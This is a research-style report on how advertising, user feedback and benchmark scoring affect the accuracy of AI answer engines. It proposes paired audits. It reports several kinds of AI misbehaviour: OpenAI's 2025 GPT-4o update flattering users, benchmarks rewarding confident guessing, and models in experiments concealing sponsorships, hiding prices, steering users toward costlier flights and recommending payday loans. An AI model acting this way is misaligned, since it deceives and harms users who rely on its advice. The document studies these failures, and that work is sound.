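A better experiment would keep the facts the same and vary the hedges and sources. For the green pool, one version would be a flat statement that the water has algae. Another would add "I'm not sure, but" before that statement. A third would use the more specific hedge from the start of the report, about when to test for copper. Each version would appear without links, with links that support it, and with links that don't, making nine combinations.

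The version that mentions copper matters because most hedges in the earlier experiments were vague. A hedge like "I'm not sure" can worry readers without telling them what to do about it. They may react quite differently to one that tells them what to check.

People should write or at least check the hedges used in these tests, because a model asked to sound doubtful can also change the facts in its answer. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 express doubt about a correct answer to a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. Its explanation said the carts might end up moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers who distrusted that explanation may have been reacting to the physics error rather than the hedge.

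Some answers would have to be wrong, at about the rate found in real engines. In some groups the hedges would appear mainly on the wrong answers, as with a well-calibrated engine, and in others at random. Comparing these groups would show how much users gain from calibration rather than from hedging in general.

The participants would then use two of these engines for several weeks. Researchers would record which engine participants chose for each new question, how many of their decisions were correct, and whether they kept using either engine once the payments stopped. A random half would earn a bonus for correct decisions. A separately drawn random half would learn after each decision whether it was correct.

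Suppose 40 percent of people choose the hedged engine at first. If that rises to 60 percent among those who learn the outcomes, people had preferred confidence mainly because they couldn't see what it cost them. If it stays at 40 percent even though the confident engine's users keep losing bonuses, they like confidence enough to give up money for it. And if irrelevant links attract as many people as supporting ones, even among those who stand to lose money, users are responding to the appearance of sourcing.

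An academic study can measure users' choices and decisions, but later use is much harder to measure. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the share of returning users from 50 to 48 percent takes about 9,800 people in each group. The earlier calculation of when hedging is worthwhile assumed a fall of only 0.2 percentage points, which would take nearly a million people in each group to detect. Google and OpenAI have enough users for such a test, but Li and Aral think search companies are unlikely to publish such results.

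## Checking what training and benchmarks reward

Google and OpenAI already run live tests on their users, mainly to decide what to release. They also feed clicks and ratings into search rankings and model training, which can push a product towards whatever users prefer. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models, add a separate pressure by rewarding guessing.

### How clicks enter search rankings

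Suppose someone looking for help with a green pool opens the first search result and returns to the results page five seconds later. That result probably didn't help. If most people leave the first result that quickly but stay on the second, Google has a reason to swap the two.

According to a court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google records which links users click, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from a page. The document describes these records as the raw material for improving search. Google uses 13 months of them to train Navboost, one of the components it weakened in the 2020 experiment. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

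Clicks are good evidence of relevance but weaker evidence of truth. Someone who wants pool-cleaning advice will leave a page about billiards immediately, but has no reason to leave a well-written page that gives the wrong dose of chlorine, so that visit counts in the page's favour.

Written answers make clicks harder to interpret. A user who clicks nothing may have found what they needed in the text or may have given up. Companies therefore need other signals, such as ratings, follow-up questions and return visits.

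### How ratings enter a model's training

A chatbot's model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write new responses and scores them with several reward signals. These signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

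Some reward signals come from preference training. People compare two answers to the same question and choose one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. It can then score millions of answers that nobody has read, based on what people would probably choose.

The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a user wrongly believes that vacuuming kills algae. One answer corrects the mistake and another praises the user's plan. The main reward signal gives the correction 0.9 and the praise 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the correction scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.74. If they make up half, the praise scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75.

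### The April 2025 update

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones to the chatbot's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user who believes a false answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

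Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

GPT‑4o's sycophancy was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

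OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give expert testers more say. The most important change for accuracy was a commitment to block releases over problems such as hallucination, even when user tests looked good. Until then, the company had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that user feedback can make a model worse, since the company had the internal data and was admitting a mistake. It doesn't show how much users like flattery, because the update changed several things at once and the testers may have liked the better memory. An experiment could isolate flattery by randomly assigning users to get the same facts with or without praise. Comparing answers that correct a user's mistake with answers that agree with it would test accuracy more directly.

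### Return visits as a measure of success

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that people in the live test preferred the sycophantic version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily.

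In its account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its live tests measure, but doesn't say that this version raised return visits. If the employees are right, switching from ratings to return visits would not have revealed the problem, at least during that test.

Users outside the test complained almost immediately. One had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. That user could spot the flattery because they already knew the idea was bad. Public complaints are a much weaker safeguard against factual errors, which users often can't spot.

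OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People do return to tools that work, but they also return to tools that flatter them, and the number of visits doesn't distinguish the two.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI was under strong pressure to win users when ChatGPT carried no ads, but not that it gave up any accuracy to reach the goal.

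### Why guessing pays on a test

Hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, begin with a statistical problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the researchers argue that benchmark scoring discourages this.

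Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. For example, naming a random date as a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score for a guess is then

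p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so a guess has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t.

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, a slip that a later version corrects.) Under the usual rule, a model with 30 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.3 points if it guesses. With the penalty, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so it should abstain. At 80 percent confidence, its expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer.

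Web search makes a correct answer more likely, but when the retrieved pages don't settle the question, the usual scoring rule still favours guessing over abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors might get 5 or 6.

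The derivation is sound, but it shows only what earns points, not how far companies train their models to earn them. Three of the four researchers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the field's tests more than its own choices.

### Whether users would leave an engine that abstains

A benchmark can give credit for abstaining, but users may not, because they want an answer and can ask another engine if one declines. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants were less keen on an engine that merely began some answers with "I'm not sure".

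In the earlier example, an error cost the company an average of 3 cents when users noticed one in ten errors. Suppose also that a correct answer earns the company 1 cent in future business and an abstention costs it 2 cents. At 30 percent confidence, guessing loses an average of 1.8 cents, so the company does better by guessing than by abstaining.

This company should answer whenever its confidence is above 25 percent. A user who loses three times as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer, and loses nothing when the company abstains, would want it to answer only above 75 percent. The gap narrows as users notice more errors. If they notice one in five, the company's threshold rises to 57 percent.

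Users should find an abstention less annoying, and so be less likely to leave, if the engine still offers some help. It can give a less precise answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date, ask for a missing detail, or link to a page that might help.

The confidence threshold can also vary with the stakes, so the same engine could guess at a trivia question but decline to answer one about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, which leaves the choice to the company.

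Better models and better search should also make abstentions rarer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. These replies are reasonable, but none of them measures how many users an engine would lose by abstaining.

### Fewer refusals and more false claims

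Chatbots decline to answer less often than they used to. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots gave no answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024, but always gave one in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent.

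NewsGuard links both changes to web search. The chatbots no longer declined questions as too recent for their training data or too sensitive, and they began to draw on unreliable pages.

These figures also imply that the chatbots debunked the claims more often, in 65 percent of responses, up from 51 percent. The "fail rate" that NewsGuard (2025) has used, which counts both false claims and non-responses, fell from 49 to 35 percent. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on the penalty for a false answer. The table scores NewsGuard's figures under three penalties, with one point for each debunk and none for a non-response.

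| Points lost for each false answer | Score per 100 responses, August 2024 | Score per 100 responses, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 65 |
| 1 | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | −3 | −40 |

The fall in refusals doesn't fully explain the rise in repeated false claims. Among responses that did give an answer, the share repeating a false claim rose from 26 to 35 percent. The questions that chatbots used to decline may have been harder. But The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and a year later repeated almost half. Since Perplexity hadn't refused any questions in 2024, either its answers got worse or the claims got harder.

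Changes in the available sources may also have played a part. Isis Blachez, who leads NewsGuard's AI work, told Fast Company Middle East that most highly rated news sites were blocking many of the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies, while most low-quality sites were allowing them.

NewsGuard's test, like NPR's, covers only false claims that are already spreading, so it shows little about ordinary questions or the benefit of answering more of them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

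The sample for each chatbot is also small. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10 percent of responses and Gemini in 16.67 percent, which would be three and five responses out of 30. The claims change from round to round, so a harder set could raise every chatbot's rate.

In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28 percent across 11 chatbots and ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran another round in May, but its announcement gives no overall rate. The chatbots in NPR's July test debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. Chatbots may have improved since August 2025, but the tests used claims and chatbots too different to confirm it. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models were still giving it misinformation about false claims it had already written about.

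NPR's test also shows why hedges are hard to score. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a successful debunk. A benchmark that gave full credit for any caveat would reward models for burying one near the end.

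After NPR shared the queries that Bing's AI summaries had failed in the test, Microsoft abstained in another way, by no longer showing summaries for those queries. This prevents those errors but doesn't show that Bing has become better at recognising doubtful answers in general.

### How models score when errors cost points

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, the same questions that Oumi used. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The table gives the results when the questions didn't mention a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

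| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of Gemini's errors but also lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. A company that looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all of them if it deducted one point for each error.

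The researchers then stated the scoring rule in every question. Models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. When there was no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

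An answer engine would probably score better than these models, because they appear to have worked without search. With search, AI Overviews got 91 percent of the same questions right in Oumi's audit. If the other 9 percent were all wrong, AI Overviews would score 0.64 points per question with a penalty of 3 and 0.10 with a penalty of 9. Search can therefore raise scores substantially even if the engine never abstains.

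OpenAI's models are some evidence against the claim that benchmarks keep companies from rewarding caution. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions, got 16 percent right and got 21 percent wrong. The older o4-mini got 21 percent right and 77 percent wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it got fewer questions right, which is the usual measure of accuracy. When the prompts instructed both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

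Some newer tests deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also penalises errors. The website Live in the Future quotes the benchmark's "hallucination rates" as 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

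These rates are easy to misread because they exclude the questions a model got right. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of all questions correctly, so a rate of 86 percent on the remaining 43 percent means it gave false answers to about 37 percent of all questions, or about 0.65 false answers for each correct one. Live in the Future gives a ratio of 1.51 because it divides 86 by 57, but those percentages are shares of different totals.

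### Separating advertising from competition and benchmarks

Companies with and without ads face the same benchmarks. Claude, which has no ads, and Google's Gemini both scored below zero under the higher penalties. Subscription services also compete for users, and ChatGPT's sycophantic update came out when it had no ads and subscriptions were a major source of its income. Benchmarks and competition for users can therefore create pressure without advertising, though advertising could strengthen the competition by making each extra visit more valuable.

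A company could measure these pressures separately by training several versions from the same pretrained model and recording which one scores best on each measure. Suppose version A answers 92 percent of questions correctly and does best on a standard benchmark, version B answers 90 percent correctly and brings the most users back, and version C answers 88 percent correctly and earns the most from ads. Compared with choosing by the benchmark, choosing by return visits would lower accuracy by two percentage points, and choosing by ad revenue would lower it by four. If B also earned the most from ads, removing the ads wouldn't improve accuracy as long as the company still chose by return visits.

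The test would also need to check the benchmark itself by scoring a version that abstains more often. If that version gave fewer wrong answers than A but scored lower, the problem would be the scoring rule, regardless of what the company sold.

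## Testing whether payment changes the answer

Benchmarks and return visits can shape a model before any advertiser is involved. Many people suspect a more direct influence, in which a company pays and the answer changes in its favour. Payment could affect an answer in three ways, each of which needs a different test.

Suppose a maker of pool vacuums wants to reach the owner of the green pool. It could buy an ad in a labelled box beside the answer, which leaves the text unchanged. It could buy an ad inside the answer, so that one of the cleaning steps recommends its vacuum. Or it could pay the engine's owner to instruct the model to favour its products, without specifying how. An auditor can count the boxes. Ads inside the answer are harder to find, especially without labels. An instruction produces no separate ad, so an auditor can detect it only as a shift in what the model recommends across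 many answers.

As far as their public documents show, the companies sell only the first kind. Most of the laboratory evidence is about the other two.

### What the companies sell and promise

Qiu and Mei compiled most of the positions in this table from the companies' own documentation in May 2026.

| Service | Where ads appear | How the company chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, with a label, on the Free and Go plans | An auction that weights bids by relevance to the conversation |
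| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some countries, within the overview | Google's usual auctions, using advertisers' existing campaigns |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | Existing campaigns, matched to the whole conversation |
| Perplexity | None among its product listings | An algorithm ranks the listings, and advertisers can't pay to appear |
| Claude | None | Anthropic sells no ads |

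Copilot introduces its ads with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation. This makes the ad more like part of the answer than an ad in a plain box would be. OpenAI also plans to test more conversational ads, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, but has given no date. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google said in January 2026 it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app.

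When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept them out of conversations on sensitive topics, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. TechSpot reported that it also shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it judges to be minors. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

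OpenAI says that ads don't change ChatGPT's answers, and it reported in March that its ad test was having no impact on consumer trust (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). But people would lose trust only if they noticed a slant. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) objects that users can't audit the answers without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning. That is true of influence that enters during training, but outsiders can still compare an engine's answers with ads on and off.

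### Models told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants on a travel site. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to a model, encouraged but did not require each model to favour certain sponsoring airlines. The model then had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $700, and the other, on a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500.

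Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so bias toward particular brands can't explain the results.

The main results don't include the rate without the instruction, which Qiu and Mei's formula requires for comparison. Presumably few models would choose a flight at twice the price for no better schedule without the instruction, so the reported rates are probably close to the full effect.

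The second experiment is more relevant to accuracy. The user asked to book with a particular airline, and the model could bring up a more expensive sponsored flight unprompted. Every model did this in some trials, and GPT-5.1 did it in 88 percent of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the cost, duration or stopovers of either flight. But when the models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, and concealed prices 21 percent of the time.

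These answers would have passed an audit that checked only whether each sentence was true. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it left out the sponsorship 98 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues also instructed ten models to promote payday lenders where "necessary for the user's benefit" and had them advise a user in financial trouble. Nine recommended the loans at least 60 percent of the time. The tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so at most 1 percent of the time.

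In all of these tests, the researchers told the models to promote the sponsors, so the results show what would probably happen if a company gave such an instruction. They don't contradict OpenAI and Anthropic, which say advertisers don't influence their models' answers. The results apply more directly to the chatbots on travel and shopping sites, which have their own products to sell.

A company might also have trouble cancelling its instruction with a second one. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight often rose from 50 percent to more than 90. Most other models favored the customer more when given such instructions, though many still didn't put the customer first every time.

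A commercial hint doesn't always change the answer, however. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested a shopping assistant in which one model asks the user a single question and another then recommends a product. Only the first model was told which product had a sponsor. Telling it that the platform would benefit from a sale changed none of 40 recommendations, because it still nearly always asked about both products' main strengths. When it was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's, the share of recommendations for the sponsored product rose from 40 to 70 percent.

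Li's shoppers and their preferences were artificial, so the size of the effect means little. But a model judge checked 20 of the recommendations that followed slanted questions and rated all 20 consistent with what the user had said. Checking the final answer couldn't reveal the bias, because the bias lay in what the assistant hadn't asked.

### How the grading changes the result

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on 12 models. Ten were open models, which anyone can download, and two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53 percent. The original finding therefore isn't limited to the models Wu and colleagues chose.

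Maier and colleagues nearly reached a different conclusion because the first version of their software had three faults. They had built it from the original paper's description, which left out the relevant details.

- The software limited the length of the judge's verdict. A judge model that reasons before answering used up the whole allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 percent instead of roughly 65.
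- Some models delivered their answers in a data field that the software didn't read, and it stored those answers as blanks.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning. When the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, though the user would never have seen it. The rate of concealment came out at 3 percent, compared with about 96 in the original.

Even the corrected figures depend on which model grades the replies. GPT-4o found sponsored recommendations in 47 percent of the open models' replies, while two other graders found them in 65 and 71 percent of the same replies. That 24-point range is larger than many of the differences between the models being tested.

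Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's request, telling the model to make a neutral table of all the flights before recommending the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored choices fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the open models, and from 53 percent to zero in the two from OpenAI. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight, without the table, cut the open models' rate to 2.4 percent, so the table itself may have contributed little.

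This is good advice for someone who wants the cheapest flight. It is less useful to the owner of the green pool, who doesn't know what a good answer should contain and can't judge it by price. A user also has to suspect a bias before trying to counter it.

Another result suggests that these models weren't maximizing the company's revenue. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent of the fare changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model mostly recommended the sponsored flight when the user could afford it, regardless of the commission. Under an instruction like this, an advertiser that offered a larger commission would get few additional recommendations.

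### Position, persuasion and labels

Wu's and Maier's teams measured what models recommend, but people can ignore a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often people follow one. In two experiments, 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks each chose a book from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 percent of the time.

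| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

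The last column gives an average score, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

Moving from search to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The 34-point gap between the second and third rows came from the chatbot's wording. The companies' promise to keep advertisers out of the text therefore protects users much more than a promise about ad placement would.

The labels had no statistically significant effect, but given the margins of error, they could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. More than half of the people who received a warning and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

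The experiment measured influence but not accuracy, since no choice of book was wrong. People who had chosen under persuasion were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Even after Salvi and colleagues told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest. Real sponsors decide for themselves whether to advertise, and companies with poor products may need to advertise most.

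### What ads inside an answer do to its accuracy

Two studies measured accuracy. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to work ads into its replies lowered its performance on some benchmarks by roughly 2 percent. The 179 people in its user study found the ads hard to detect and tended to prefer the answers that contained them. However, benchmark questions with a fixed answer offer few chances to mention a product, so performance could drop more on requests for advice.

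*GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adding an ad to answers to questions about travel, recipes and software, where an ad fits more naturally. The simpler method puts the ad in the model's instructions. The other has the model write an ad-free answer, then inserts the ad where it disturbs the text least.

Model judges scored the answers for accuracy out of 90. The simpler method scored 62, and three versions of the other method scored 79 to 80. The score combines relevance with factual correctness, so some of the gap may come from answers that went off topic to discuss the product but contained no false claims. The comparison also doesn't show how far either method scores below an answer with no ad.

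The less accurate method has commercial advantages. It produced about half as much text, which makes it cheaper to run, and in a test based on product searches its estimated click rate was 42 percent, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the more accurate method. A company that looked only at clicks and computing costs would choose it. However, Hu and colleagues found that it also lowered users' trust, which might deter a company that valued returning users.

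Leaving the answer unchanged avoids this problem, and users may prefer it if the company labels its ads. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of identical answers with the same ad in different places. Labelling the ad as sponsored shifted people's preference towards having it at the end. More noticeable positions tended to be less popular, which gives advertisers a reason to push for placements users don't want.

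### Ads on live services

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, August 2026) is the largest academic audit of ChatGPT's ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, all clearly separate from the text of the answers. Three of the researchers later wrote an article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, about who sees the ads (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026).

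Accounts that represented poorer people received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of receiving one by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference multiplies the odds by about 0.36, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern, and it doesn't show whether ads affect accuracy. But if ads did make answers worse, people on low incomes would be more exposed to the harm, and they are also less able to pay for an ad-free plan.

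On 23 July 2026, SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking search results, put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in the United States and got ads on 25.9 percent of them (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). That is far above the academic audit's rate of about one ad per 35 conversations, probably in part because SE Ranking asked only commercial questions. Rates also vary by subject, with ads appearing in 47 percent of conversations about video games in the data that Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*.

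SE Ranking also compared ChatGPT with Google's AI Mode:

| Subject of the question | ChatGPT answers with ads | AI Mode answers with ads |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 28.7% | 2.6% |
| News and politics | 28.8% | 6.8% |
| Finance | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| All commercial questions | 25.9% | 29.5% |

The healthcare figure may still be compatible with OpenAI's promise about sensitive topics, because the questions were commercial and choosing an electric toothbrush isn't a sensitive topic. The finance figure shows that the exclusions Google applies to AI Overviews don't keep finance ads out of AI Mode.

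Every ChatGPT ad in this count appeared below the answer. The answer named the advertiser in 4.4 percent of cases and cited its website in 3.6 percent. In AI Mode, the answer cited the advertiser's site in 11.5 percent of cases. Deda concludes that paying for an ad rarely gets a company into the answer.

The figures fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because nobody knows how often the same companies would have appeared without buying ads. If they would have been named 4.4 percent of the time anyway, the ads made no difference, but if the rate would have been 3 percent, the ads produced nearly a third of the mentions. Low numbers could even mean that advertising made the companies less likely to be named, as with the advertising airline that Brin and Page found missing from the free results.

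These two audits describe where the ads are and who sees them, and they support the companies' claim that ads are separate from the answer text. Neither compares answers with ads on and off, so they can't show whether the ads change the text.

### How to run a paired test

Such a comparison is possible on ChatGPT because users on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages. Search Engine World notes that Go subscribers don't have this option. An auditor could put the same question to the same Free account twice on the same day, once with ads on and once with them off. The ads-off version should come first for half the questions. The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation with the account's memory turned off, and check that both settings use the same model.

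The test should compare the two settings rather than compare answers that happened to carry an ad with answers that didn't. The ad system matches ads to the conversation, so answers with vacuum ads would mention vacuums more often even if the ads had no influence on the text.

The questions should include many that attract ads, such as how to clean a green pool, and some that almost never do, such as when a treaty was signed. If ads affect the answers, the difference should be larger for the first group. An equal difference in both groups would suggest that the setting changes something else.

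Before grading, the auditor removes the ads and anything else that reveals the setting, then shuffles the answers. The graders judge three things:

- **Truth:** whether each factual claim is correct.
- **Omissions:** whether the answer covers a checklist that experts wrote in advance. For the pool, that would include the warning never to mix acid and chlorine.
- **Brands:** which companies the answer names, how favourably it describes them and whether it gives their prices. The list to look for comes from the ads that appeared when the question ran with ads on.

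A program can count brand names, but people should judge the descriptions, because models are inconsistent judges. The eight that Ai and colleagues tested changed at least about a quarter of their decisions when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The auditor should also have a model write some deliberately biased answers, using an instruction like the one Wu and colleagues used, and mix them in with the others without telling the graders. If the graders miss them, finding no bias in the other answers doesn't show that there is none. This check would probably have exposed the faults that Maier and colleagues found in their software.

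Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, many pairs will differ by chance. Chance should add an advertiser about as often as it removes one, so a large imbalance between the two suggests that the ads had an effect. Suppose that out of 5,000 questions, 180 produce an answer that names the advertiser only with ads on, and 120 only with ads off. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. The ads would have added a net 60 mentions, or 1.2 percentage points. If the counts were 155 and 145, the gap could easily be due to chance.

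Pairing also makes it easier to detect a difference in error rates. The earlier comparison of error rates of 10 and 11 percent needed nearly 15,000 answers in each group. If only 8 percent of pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, about 6,300 questions are enough, each asked twice. That is still a lot for accounts with a reduced message limit, so the auditor would need many such accounts.

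If OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, as it says it does, the test should find no difference. A clear difference would be strong evidence against that claim, while a large test that found none would support it better than anything published so far.

A null result wouldn't rule out advertisers influencing the model during training. To check for that, the auditor could repeat the ads-off half with the same questions whenever OpenAI releases a new model. Suppose mentions of companies that advertise rise from 4 to 6 percent of answers between two models, while mentions of similar companies that don't advertise rise from 4 to 5 percent. The extra percentage point might come from favouritism, but advertisers probably also work harder to get their websites cited.

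## Measuring how many clicks answers take from websites

Money could affect accuracy through websites' income as well as through advertisers. If people read an answer without visiting its sources, those sites lose income, and later answers may have worse pages to draw on. The size of this threat depends on how many visits the sites lose, and published estimates range from about 5 percent to about 60 percent.

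### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

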